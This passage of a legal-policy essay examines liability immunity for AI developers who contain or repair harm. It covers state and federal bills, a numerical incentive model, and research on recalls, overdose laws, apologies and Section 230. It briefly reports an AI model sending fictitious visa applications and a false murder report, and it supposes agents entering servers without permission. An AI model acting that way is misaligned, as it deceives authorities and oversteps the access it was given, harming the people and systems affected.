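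The bill also lets a developer with a similar protocol comply in other ways. One is to agree to be bound by the safety requirements that the EU has adopted for general-purpose models, which include reporting serious incidents. A developer that did this would at least have to report incidents after release, though it would not have to repair the harm.

If engineers send out a patch that causes $1 billion of damage, the shield probably does not apply, because people decided to send the patch and no model acted alone. The shield might apply if the developer instead releases an unsupervised clean-up agent that enters thousands of servers without permission and does the same damage. This would give developers a legal reason to keep people out of repairs, when a legislature should want the opposite.

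OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April 2026, arguing that it focused on the most serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, saying that transparency rules should come with accountability. They disagreed about immunity for the original harm, so a company could consistently reject SB 3444 and accept immunity for containing or repairing harm.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

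California considered and then abandoned a broader protection from liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version of the bill, under which private organisations chosen by the state attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. Anyone sued over injury or property damage caused by a certified product would have had a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

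The product had to be certified at the time of the injury. This gave the developer some reason to keep fixing it, because a certifier had to withdraw certification from a product that no longer met its requirements. The certifier also had to plan how developers would report incidents and correct failures to comply.

However, each certifier had to specify which updates would require renewed certification. An emergency patch might have been large enough to require it, leaving the repaired product uncertified for a time. A developer thinking only about liability might have preferred to leave the faulty but certified version running.

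The committee objected mainly to the protection from liability for the original harm. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee warned that deployers would have a reason not to examine certified products, because what they learned could make a later injury look intentional. It also feared that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards.

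Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill. A group of academics and civil society experts supported it because they thought AI was changing too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could set better standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that a company could already point to its compliance with good standards in court, and that injured people should not lose their claims when the standards were bad. A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy argued that the shield would let developers recklessly cut corners under commercial pressure.

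Business groups opposed the bill too, although it offered their members immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the bill's terms were too vague and that the attorney general's office was the wrong body to choose certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred existing standards bodies and worried that the new bodies would underrepresent industry. Companies may therefore value immunity less than its critics assume if it comes with supervision they dislike.

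In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which a plaintiff could have overcome with contrary evidence. The committee approved the bill by ten votes to none, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). That analysis covers a January 2026 version built around a new state commission. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which summarises successive versions, shows that the presumption was later removed too.

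Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney's office called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent safety assessments. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising expert auditors. Developers do not have to hire a recognised auditor. If someone sues over harm from the development, modification or use of AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

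This could help a developer that repairs harm, but only a little. If an audit covered the developer's procedure for emergency patches, the developer could use the audit as evidence that the procedure was sound. The plaintiff could answer that the engineers didn't follow the procedure at the time, or that the auditors had found weaknesses that nobody fixed. The jury would still have to decide whether the developer made the repair carefully.

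### Curing a violation in Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado go further in rewarding companies that correct their own mistakes. Under Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, the state attorney general must notify a company of a violation and give it 60 days to fix it before suing. The company avoids the suit if it fixes the violation in that time, explains in writing how, supplies supporting documents and changes its policies to prevent a repeat.

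HB 149 also gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through feedback, testing or state guidelines. Discovery through an internal review counts too, if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The wording of the defence does not mention fixing the violation.

Colorado's 2024 AI law set a stricter test, under which a company had to discover and cure the violation and otherwise comply with a recognised risk framework. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while it considered changes, so the 2024 text is more useful as a drafting example than as a statement of current Colorado law.

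Colorado's version is the better model because it made the repair a condition of the defence. But in both states a "violation" means a breach of the AI statute, which may have little to do with the harm to victims. Texas mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intention of causing certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. Colorado's 2024 law concerned discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. If an agent unexpectedly left a package on a clinic's server, it would probably breach neither law, so the developer would have no violation to cure.

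Both laws also left enforcement to the attorney general, so the defences apply only against the state. If a lender found that its model had been rejecting qualified older applicants and corrected it, the lender could defeat the attorney general's case under the Colorado text. An applicant who lost a house because of the rejection could still sue under any other law that gave them a claim, since a cure under the AI statute does not compensate anyone.

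### Strict liability and repairs

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill from U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. Under its strict liability provision, a developer would have to pay for harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it had "exercised all possible care". The harm could be financial, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent might have a claim that ordinary negligence law would deny.

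The bill's test for a defect applies at the time of sale or distribution, so a later repair would not affect whether the product was defective. Its test for failure to warn likewise depends on what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the product left its control. A developer that warned every customer a month later would still be liable for harm that a defect had already caused, though the warning might prevent further harm and so reduce the total damages.

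A repair could also create a new strict liability claim. If the developer distributes a patched version, a court might treat it as a separate product and ask whether it was defective when released. The engineers' haste could then matter less than it would in a negligence case.

The bill does help some customers that make repairs. A business that substantially modifies an AI product normally takes on a developer's liability, but a change that "solely reduces or mitigates" a risk does not count as a substantial modification. A hospital could therefore block a model's dangerous answers without becoming liable as a developer. But if the hospital's filter also hid some correct drug warnings, a patient could argue that it replaced one risk with another and so did not "solely" reduce risk.

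The AI LEAD Act would also restrict the contracts that developers rely on when they shut down or patch a product. A developer could not enforce a term that waived a customer's rights or unreasonably limited liability for harm from the AI product. If a developer asked a customer to sign a release before a clean-up, the release might be enforceable if it covered only mistakes the engineers made during the clean-up, but probably not if it also waived claims about the faulty product.

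The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a harsher law for states to adopt. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models. Such harm includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage over 12 months. The institute argues that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of a frontier model, so the company that profits from the model should pay for the harm it causes. It also objects that developers use contracts to pass liability to customers who can do little to test the models.

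The ARCH Act does not reduce a developer's liability in return for good repairs, but the developer still has a strong reason to make them. Suppose a model has caused $900 million of property damage in ten months and would cause another $400 million in the next two if nobody intervened. Without intervention, the developer would be strictly liable for $1.3 billion. If it acts quickly and holds the total to $980 million, it stays below the threshold and owes nothing under the Act, although the victims may have claims under other laws.

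The threshold makes a faulty repair unusually expensive. If the patched model causes another $50 million of damage, the total rises to $1.03 billion and the developer becomes strictly liable for all of it, however carefully it prepared the patch. Shutting the model down may also create a problem. If power companies depended on the model, a plaintiff might argue that the sudden shutdown disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer could answer that the model did not cause the disruption, because it was no longer running.

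Only frontier developers that contributed to the model could be liable under the ARCH Act, so an unrelated laboratory or hired security firm that helped would be exempt, though it would still be liable for negligence under existing law. Developers of open-weight models would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, even if they issued a public warning or a corrected version.

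### What federal officials have told developers

The federal government has emphasized repairs more than these bills do, but mostly in statements with no clear legal force. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect developers from state penalties for other people's unlawful use of their models, as Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) explains. This would help a developer whose customer used its model for fraud, but it would be much less useful to one whose own agent had entered a clinic's server.

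By October the administration was stressing developers' responsibility. Anthropic had reported that its Claude model submitted fictitious visa applications to the State Department and sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police. The White House task force responded that reporting incidents and repairing harm were not optional (RMF24, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But RMF24 notes that the statement did not specify any penalty.

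Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. He told CNBC on 16 October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any AI wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The next day he said that, after the visa incident, officials had told Anthropic to "assist the entities that have had this happen to them, patch their systems", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The article also quotes him as saying "you are responsible" of companies whose products hack websites.

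Clayton's instruction would give Anthropic little protection if a patch went wrong. The Deepwater Horizon contractors were following an official whom a federal statute had put in charge of the clean-up, but no federal statute gives Clayton that role. The State Department can let Anthropic's engineers into its own systems, but Clayton cannot authorize them to enter the Philadelphia police's systems.

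Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, predicted that the administration's reliance on legal liability would lead to disputes over who should pay. Within a month, however, officials at a White House meeting on 12 November urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, according to an unnamed official. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents.

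Other reports suggest that the leniency was meant instead for companies that are attacked. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes options for encouraging providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force was encouraging regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

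These two accounts are consistent. Under both, the clinic might avoid a fine for failing to keep an agent out of its patient records, but the agent's developer would get no relief. A developer should not assume the recommendation covers it until an agency publishes a policy that does.

Justice Department guidance may eventually be more useful. On 5 November the department announced its own AI task force, which will develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That guidance could explain how prosecutors would treat engineers who enter someone else's computer to remove a harmful package, as an existing department policy does for good-faith security research.

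The White House task force and six leading technology companies discussed oversight commitments at a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, as Aktuálně.cz's *Experti varují před AI, Trump brzdit nechce* reports. The task force could propose a rule on repairs in its own recommendations, which are due in February.

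### Why leniency does not stop private suits

A regulator that promises not to act gives up only its own enforcement. It cannot waive the clinic's negligence claim, which belongs to the clinic. Congress could bar that claim by statute, and an agency regulation can sometimes override state law if Congress has given the agency enough authority. A recommendation to treat companies leniently for a year does not bar the claim or override state law.

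The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a related argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). A woman fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's manufacturer for not fitting a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied guards and decided not to require them, but the Court unanimously allowed the suit. The Coast Guard's decision did not give manufacturers a federal right to sell engines without guards. Similarly, an agency that declined to punish a developer for a bad patch would not have decided that the clinic must bear the loss.

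Leniency may also expire before the private claims do. Plaintiffs in many states have two or three years to sue for negligence, so a developer could report an incident during the 12-month leniency period, escape a penalty, and still face the victims' suits the following year. The victims might also use the report as evidence. If the developer wrote to a regulator on 3 March that its removal tool was crashing servers, a clinic whose server crashed on 10 March could cite that letter to show that the developer already knew about the problem.

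An agency could reduce this risk by keeping reports confidential, but the plaintiff might still get the underlying facts from the developer's records and employees. A legislature that wanted to protect candid reports would have to decide separately whether plaintiffs could use them in court. Immunity for containing or repairing harm would not settle that question, because the same report might also be evidence about the original harm.

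### Repairs as evidence of fault

The law already limits how a plaintiff can use a developer's repairs against it in court. Suppose that after crashing the clinic's server, the developer changes its removal tool to check for programs that need the package. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which applies in federal courts, generally prevents the clinic's lawyer from telling the jury that the developer admitted its mistake by fixing it. A plaintiff cannot use measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely as evidence of negligence, other culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning.

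The rule has two justifications. A repair is weak evidence of fault, because even a careful company will learn from an accident. And if plaintiffs could use repairs to prove fault, some defendants might leave a danger in place to avoid giving them evidence.

A plaintiff can still use the repair for other purposes. If the developer claims that its tool could not have checked for dependent programs, the clinic may show that the developer added such a check a week later, to prove that the check was feasible. The clinic may also use the repair to contradict a witness, but courts usually keep this exception narrow because almost any repair could be said to contradict a defendant who denies fault.

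Control may be the most important exception for AI. A company that supplied a base model might deny that it controlled the agent another company built with it. If the supplier later disabled the agent remotely, the plaintiff could use the shutdown as evidence of control. The supplier could avoid this by admitting that it could shut the agent down, but that admission might strengthen the argument that it should have acted sooner.

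Rule 407 applies only to measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. Suppose the developer corrects its agent on Monday, and a package the agent had left earlier wipes an owner's records on Friday. Rule 407 does not exclude evidence of the correction, because it came before the injury. The owner could use it to argue that the developer knew about the danger on Monday and should have sent a warning.

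State rules can be narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a strict liability case, the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs show that a vehicle manufacturer had switched to a stronger metal for its gearboxes after their accident. The court doubted that a company selling thousands of vehicles would leave them unimproved, and risk many more claims, just to keep evidence from one plaintiff. That reasoning applies well to a developer with a million customers and a fault that keeps causing harm. It is less persuasive for a one-off repair on a single server, where the developer has fewer future claims to prevent.

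Rule 407 would not help the developer with the clinic's main complaint, because the clinic says the removal itself was careless and has to be able to tell the jury about it. The rule protects only the improvements that the developer makes to its tool after the removal.

Many federal courts also refuse to apply the rule to investigations after an accident, reasoning that finding the cause of a harm does not by itself make the harm less likely. A developer may therefore be able to keep a quiet correction to its removal tool out of evidence, but if it publishes a detailed account of what went wrong, the plaintiff may read that account to the jury. Since federal officials are asking developers to be this open, a legislature should consider protecting parts of these reports too, such as the engineers' early opinions about who was at fault, but not the logs and other facts, which the plaintiff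 would still need.

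## How immunity changes the decision to intervene

Rule 407 rests partly on a guess about how companies behave. Remedial immunity rests on a similar guess, that some developers would not repair a harm if doing so exposed them to new claims. A simple model shows when that guess is likely to be right and when the immunity would encourage clean-ups that do more harm than good.

### Four cases

A developer that cares only about money will clean up if

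s × A > C + L

Here A is the harm that the clean-up would avoid, s is the share of that harm that the developer would otherwise have to pay for, C is the cost of the work, and L is the liability it expects for added harm. Society as a whole gains if

A > C + D

where D is all the added harm, whoever ends up paying for it. To keep things simple, assume that without immunity the developer expects to pay for all the added harm, so L equals D. With immunity, L is zero.

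In the table, the work costs $1 million and the expected added harm is $2 million. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Case | Avoided harm | Part the developer would have paid | Developer's gain without immunity | Developer's gain with immunity | Society's gain if it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Little original liability | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| (b) Little harm to avoid | 2.5 | 1.25 | −1.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
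| (c) Full original liability | 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| (d) Case (a), bound to continue | 10 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 5 or more |

Case (a) is the best argument for the immunity. The developer would have to pay for only 20% of the original harm, perhaps because most of the losses are purely financial. Without the immunity, cleaning up would cost it $3 million and save it $2 million in damages, so it does nothing and the victims lose $10 million. The immunity lowers the developer's cost to $1 million, so it cleans up and society gains $7 million.

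The immunity also changes the decision in case (b), but for the worse. The agent's packages might be dormant, which would make removing them riskier than leaving them. With immunity, the developer is $250,000 better off removing them, because other people bear the $2 million of added harm.

In case (c) the developer would act anyway, and the immunity merely moves $2 million from the developer to the people the clean-up harms.

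Case (d) adds a duty to continue. Suppose the developer sees a 20% chance that starting would commit it to another $10 million of work. That adds $2 million to its expected cost, so the developer doesn't start, even with the immunity. Society might still have gained $5 million after paying for the extra work, or more if that work avoided further harm. A duty to give notice before stopping might cost the developer $50,000, which would not change its decision.

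### When the immunity does good

With these costs, the immunity changes the decision only if the developer's share of the avoided harm is between $1 million and $3 million. Below $1 million, the work isn't worth doing even with it, and above $3 million, the developer would do the work without the immunity.

If a developer would pay for 20% of the original harm, immunity changes its decision when the clean-up would avoid between $5 million and $15 million of harm. Every clean-up in that range is worthwhile, because the work and the added harm together cost $3 million. At 50%, the range is $2 million to $6 million, and clean-ups that avoid less than $3 million of harm cost more than the harm they avoid. At 100%, the range is $1 million to $3 million, so none of the clean-ups in it are worthwhile. Immunity therefore never leads a developer that expects to pay for all of the original harm to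 do a worthwhile clean-up that it would not have done anyway. This supports reserving the immunity for developers that the law does not hold responsible for the original harm.

A legislature could also induce the developer to clean up in case (a) by increasing what it owes for the original harm. If the developer had to pay 40% instead of 20%, cleaning up would save it $4 million and cost it $3 million, and the people harmed by the clean-up would keep their claims.

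The model probably exaggerates the need for immunity, because developers are usually liable for added harm only if they were careless. If careful engineers could bring the expected liability in case (a) below $1 million, the developer would act without immunity. The cost of proving in court that it was careful, and the chance that a jury would disagree, might still stop it. A developer also has reasons to act that the model leaves out, such as keeping its customers.

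### Less care before release

The gain in case (a) can disappear once we account for the developer's earlier choices. Suppose a $1.5 million test before release would prevent an incident that is otherwise certain to happen. Without immunity, the developer expects to pay $2 million after the incident, so it runs the test and nobody is harmed. With immunity, it can expect to pay only $1 million for the clean-up, so it skips the test, and society loses $3 million instead of $1.5 million.

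The example is artificial, since no test is that reliable. But the effect is real whenever the same developer chooses both how carefully to release a system and whether to repair it afterwards. An unrelated laboratory doesn't choose how carefully the system is released, so protecting it does not have this effect.

The immunity can also make the developer less careful during the clean-up. Suppose that $300,000 of the $1 million cost pays for installing the patch in stages, and that without this precaution the expected added harm would be $4 million rather than $2 million. A liable developer would spend $300,000 to save $2 million, but a fully protected one has no financial reason to. In case (a), the clean-up would still benefit society, but the gain would fall from $7 million to $5.3 million. A fault exception can restore the incentive to take this precaution if the developer expects a court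 to call skipping it grossly negligent or reckless.

An owner who expects the developer to remove any harmful package may stop paying for its own monitoring, just as an owner who got the developer's email cancelled a contractor. But the immunity also encourages some self-protection, because an owner who knows it can't sue over a botched removal has more reason to keep backups. Neither effect helps the accounting firm on the shared server much if it has never heard of the agent.

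### The economics of rescue

*Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (Landes and Posner, 1978) gave an early economic account of why people rescue each other. In the model, an emergency leaves no time for the victim and the rescuer to agree on a price, but the rescuer is somewhat altruistic and counts part of the victim's benefit as their own. If the risk and trouble of a rescue are equivalent to losing $100, someone who values a stranger's gain at 1% of their own will attempt it when it is worth more than $10,000 to the stranger.

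The developer makes the same kind of calculation, except that the law, rather than altruism, gives it a share in the victim's benefit. The law can encourage rescue by rewarding rescuers, as maritime law has long done for people who save ships, by penalising those who refuse to help, or by reducing the burden of helping, as an immunity does.

Landes and Posner doubted that penalties for failing to rescue would work well. People who feared liability might avoid places where someone could need them. A strong swimmer, for example, might choose an empty beach. A legal duty could also deprive rescuers of public admiration, because observers might think they had acted only to avoid being sued.

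A developer can't avoid its own incidents so easily, but it can avoid discovering them. It may choose to examine its logs less often if finding a harmful package commits it to a long clean-up. The argument about admiration matters less for a company that needs to repair its reputation anyway. Landes and Posner were mainly concerned with strangers, and did not ask how a rescuer's legal protection affects the care it takes to avoid creating the emergency.

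### Buying back a dangerous product

A manufacturer resembles an AI developer more closely than a swimmer does. *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) models a manufacturer that learns how dangerous its product is only after selling it. Customers learn how much they value the product by using it. The manufacturer can pay a fixed cost to contact them all, and then either warn them or offer to buy the product back. Spier assumes that warnings are accurate and that the manufacturer cannot commit to a buyback price in advance.

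With no liability, the manufacturer gains nothing by contacting anyone, so it stays silent. Under strict liability, it has to compensate every injured customer, which gives it a reason to get the product back. But it will offer customers too little to return the product, and it will make these offers too rarely.

In an invented example, a manufacturer has 1,000 customers who value continued use of its product at amounts spread evenly from $100 to $1,100. It discovers that each unit will cause an average of $500 in injuries. Ideally, the 400 customers who value the product at less than $500 would stop using it, which would save society $80,000 before the cost of contacting them. But to buy back more units, the manufacturer has to offer a higher price for every unit. It does best by offering $300, which only 200 customers accept. It saves $200 on each, or $40,000 in total.

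If contacting everyone costs $50,000, the manufacturer will not make the offer. Yet even its low offer would be worthwhile overall, because the 200 customers who accepted would gain another $20,000 between them, most of them having valued the product at well under $300. The manufacturer ignores that gain, much as the developer in case (a) ignores the 80% of avoided harm that it wouldn't have to pay for.

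Spier finds that a duty to warn can do better. Under this rule, the manufacturer pays for injuries only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost. In the example, staying silent could cost the manufacturer $500,000, so it spends the $50,000 to warn customers. Customers who have received the warning bear the cost of their own injuries, and the 400 who should stop using the product do so.

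To apply this rule accurately, a court would have to know how dangerous the product was, how much customers valued it and what it cost to contact them. Spier calls these "heroic assumptions". Under strict liability, a court needs only evidence of the injuries that occurred.

The model also covers investment in safety before the sale. If buyers can see how safe a product is, the manufacturer invests most when it has no liability, less under strict liability, and least under the duty to warn. Buyers pay more for a safer product if they know that nobody will warn them later. A good system of warnings partly replaces that early investment in safety, and Spier finds that society is better off overall.

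AI developers cannot rely much on this argument. The clinic never bought the agent, so it had no chance to pay extra for a safer one. Spier acknowledges that if buyers cannot observe safety, a manufacturer that escapes liability by sending a warning may invest too little in preventing harm, and strict liability may then work better. The same is probably true when the victims are strangers. Her model also leaves out harm caused by the intervention itself, since a buyback never breaks anything. The model helps explain why companies repair too little, but it does not show that immunity is the right remedy.

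### Victims who refuse the repair

Some owners will refuse a clean-up or ignore the developer's messages. Hua (2011), in *Product Recall and Liability*, asks what should happen to customers who do not return a recalled product. In his model, the firm learns how likely its product is to cause harm, and customers learn how serious the harm would be for them.

Under what Hua calls the "no duty to return" rule, the firm is just as liable after a recall as before it, so it may recall too rarely or pay customers too little for the trouble of returning the product. Under the "full duty to return" rule, a recall ends the firm's liability for later harm. This encourages the firm to recall, but more customers respond, and having to deal with all of them discourages it. Hua finds that the rule may or may not produce more recalls or make society better off.

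Another invented example shows how a full duty can backfire. The developer's package is on five systems. One owner faces an expected loss of $300,000, and the other four face expected losses of $50,000 each. Removing the package costs the developer $100,000 per system and costs each owner $20,000 in lost business. Courts award owners only 80% of their losses, so the developer expects to pay $400,000 if it does nothing.

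Suppose first that owners keep their claims even if they refuse help. The owner with the large loss accepts help because it would otherwise bear $60,000. The other four would each bear only $10,000, so they refuse. The developer pays $100,000 for the removal and expects to pay $160,000 in damages, a total of $260,000, so it makes the offer.

If owners who refuse help lose their claims, all five accept. The developer then has to spend $500,000 on removals, so it would rather say nothing and pay $400,000, and the owner who most needed help gets none. Hua also considers a compromise that reduces the firm's liability after a recall without ending it.

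The specimen clause does not grant this kind of immunity, because it preserves all claims for the original harm. But developers may well ask for it, since it seems unfair to make them pay an owner who refused a free repair. Hua's result suggests that a legislature should be cautious about granting it.

### A repair that reveals the harm

Remedial immunity does not remove one strong reason not to act, which is that victims may find out who harmed them. In *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, Ben-Shahar (2005) models a manufacturer that privately receives signs that its product is dangerous. A recall would prevent some future harm, but people would also take it as a confession, so customers who had blamed their injuries on something else, or on nothing, would sue.

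Ben-Shahar's main example is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in September 2004 after a study linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A patient who has a heart attack can't easily tell whether the drug or years of fatty food caused it, and the withdrawal prompted thousands of suits. He also reports that Bayer faced no suits over its cholesterol drug Baycol before recalling it, and close to 15,000 within a year of the recall.

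He concludes, surprisingly, that heavier liability can lead to fewer and later recalls. The same effect can arise in case (a), where a developer with immunity gains $1 million by cleaning up. Suppose the clean-up also alerts earlier victims of the same agent, who then claim $3 million from the developer. Acting now loses it $2 million, so it keeps quiet. If the law doubled what every victim could recover, the developer would lose $3 million by acting, because the clean-up would save it $4 million but cost $1 million and bring $6 million in claims.

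This complicates the suggestion that a legislature could make developers act by raising their liability for the original harm. Higher liability works when victims already know what happened to them, as Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, but it may give developers more reason to stay silent when victims don't know.

Ben-Shahar proposes reducing liability, perhaps significantly. He assumes that a court can never verify what the manufacturer knew when it made its decision, but that may be less true of a developer whose logs record what an agent did and when an employee looked. A duty to notify victims, with penalties for silence, would address the problem more directly than reducing liability. If the developer must tell victims anyway, the claims that follow are no longer a reason to avoid the clean-up.

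### Overdoses

The best data on whether immunity changes behaviour come from drug overdoses. Opioids often kill slowly enough for a companion to get help, but the companion may also be carrying drugs. In a Pittsburgh survey of drug users with overdose training, participants had called the emergency number in only 10% of the 249 overdoses they reported, and 71% of participants cited fear of the police as a reason for not calling. Many states responded with overdose good-samaritan laws, which protect a person who calls for help from prosecution for possessing drugs. Other laws made it easier and legally safer for ordinary people to give naloxone, a drug that temporarily reverses an opioid overdose.

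Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, tested both kinds of law using death records from 1999 to 2014. They compared changes in opioid deaths in states that passed a law with changes over the same years in states that had not. This design controls for permanent differences between states and for shocks that hit the whole country, but it can mislead if something else changed in the states around the time they passed the laws.

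Naloxone laws were associated with 9% to 10% fewer opioid deaths. All the estimates for good-samaritan laws also showed fewer deaths, but they were too imprecise to rule out no effect. A 2017 working paper by the same team had estimated effects of about the same size for both laws, so there may have been too little data to detect an effect of the good-samaritan laws. By the end of 2014, only 22 states and the District of Columbia had an overdose good-samaritan law, and many of those laws were quite new.

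McClellan and colleagues (2018) found 15% fewer overdose deaths after states adopted good-samaritan laws, but Atkins, Durrance and Kim (2019) found no significant effect.

The evidence on naloxone is also weaker than it first appears. Rees and colleagues found that the fall in deaths seemed to come from states that legislated before 2011. *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022) used the different dates on which states passed their laws and found no net measurable fall in deaths, but more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts. The two studies may be compatible if the later laws did less than the early ones.

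Doleac and Mukherjee's findings fit the worry that people take more risks when rescue is easier. In the working paper, Rees and colleagues looked for this in surveys of recreational painkiller use and found little sign of it. Their estimates suggest that an increase of more than about 1% is unlikely among people aged 18 to 25, but they could not rule out an increase of 12% among those aged 26 and over. More emergency visits could also mean that more people survived long enough to reach a hospital.

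Neither the good-samaritan laws nor the naloxone laws isolate the effect of protection from civil suits, which is the main difficulty in using them to assess remedial immunity. The good-samaritan laws protect callers from prosecution. The naloxone laws combine protection from suits and prosecution with easier access to the drug, so any of the three could explain a fall in deaths.

In the working paper, naloxone laws that removed criminal liability for possessing the drug without a prescription were associated with 13% fewer opioid deaths. Laws without that provision had no clear effect in the same analysis, although another statistical method gave a different pattern. If fear of prosecution stops people from helping, immunity from civil suits will do little to change their decision. The same reasoning applies to a developer's engineer who could face criminal charges for entering a clinic's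 server.

People also have to know about the law. More than a year after Washington State passed its overdose law, a survey in Seattle found that few police officers and paramedics had heard of it. Awareness rose sharply after a training video.

### Rescues without the help of a statute

Hyman (2006) counted rescues and failures to rescue in the United States. According to the University of Illinois, he found the failures in media reports and other sources, and the rescues in records from the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about 20 other organisations that give awards for heroism. Rescues outnumbered failures by 740 to 1, and the country averaged 1.7 known failures a year.

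These numbers are strong evidence against the claim that strangers rarely help, but they don't show how often people help, because both counts are incomplete. A bystander who walks away from a drowning may leave no witness, and most rescuers never receive an award. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?*, Hyman describes how a publicised failure to help sets off a predictable public reaction. That reaction makes newspapers more likely to report the shocking cases, but not the ordinary ones.

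The count of rescues also didn't test the effect of immunity. Every state had some good-samaritan statute by then, and the count doesn't distinguish people who acted because of the law from those who had never heard of it. It does suggest that many people help for reasons unrelated to liability, and that immunity doesn't change their decision.

### Apologies and better-informed victims

Doctors often avoid apologising for a bad outcome because they fear a patient will use the apology in court. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws to keep apologies out of malpractice trials. Legislators hoped that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue and more willing to settle.

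McMichael and colleagues tested this with insurance data covering about 90% of the doctors in one specialty nationwide. They found that the laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment among doctors who regularly performed surgery. Among the other doctors, the laws increased both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment.

Their explanation is that patients do not always know that a doctor made a mistake. Surgical patients are more likely to be aware of the risks, so they learn less from an apology. If a doctor misses something in a routine appointment, the patient may learn of it only from the apology. The law stops the patient from quoting the apology in court but not from hiring a lawyer and finding other evidence.

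Ben-Shahar predicted this effect for recalls. It suggests that a developer would still have reason to fear warning its victims, either under a law that protected only the warning itself or under the leniency towards reporting that officials discussed in November 2026.

More lawsuits are not necessarily bad, because some of these patients presumably had good claims that they would never have discovered otherwise. But legislators had promised fewer suits, and doctors who relied on that promise may regret it. The study covers a single specialty, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. It also measures claims and payments rather than how often doctors apologised.

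### A bulletin board in 1994

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the best-known immunity that Congress designed to encourage companies to clean up. It grew out of a libel suit against Prodigy, an online service that ran bulletin boards for about two million subscribers. In October 1994, an anonymous user wrote on Prodigy's finance board that Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, had committed fraud in a share offering, and the firm sued Prodigy.

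In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not review posts, like a bookshop, which is liable for a libel only if it knows or has reason to know about it. Its rival Prodigy advertised itself as a service for families. Prodigy published rules for users, ran software that screened for offensive words, and appointed volunteers who could delete posts. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper. Prodigy could therefore be liable for a libel it had never noticed, though it received some 60,000 messages a day.

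(Stratton Oakmont's founder later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

The court punished Prodigy for an incomplete clean-up, since the firm's complaint was about a post that Prodigy had missed. A service that deleted nothing would have been safer from liability. Similarly, a developer that contacts nobody may owe less than one that sets out to write to everybody but stops after nine systems.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230(c)(2), which protects an online service from liability on account of "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material it considers objectionable. It also protects those who supply the technical means of restricting access. According to the conference report, one of the section's purposes was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*. Treating Prodigy as a publisher because it deleted posts would make it liable on account of the deletions.

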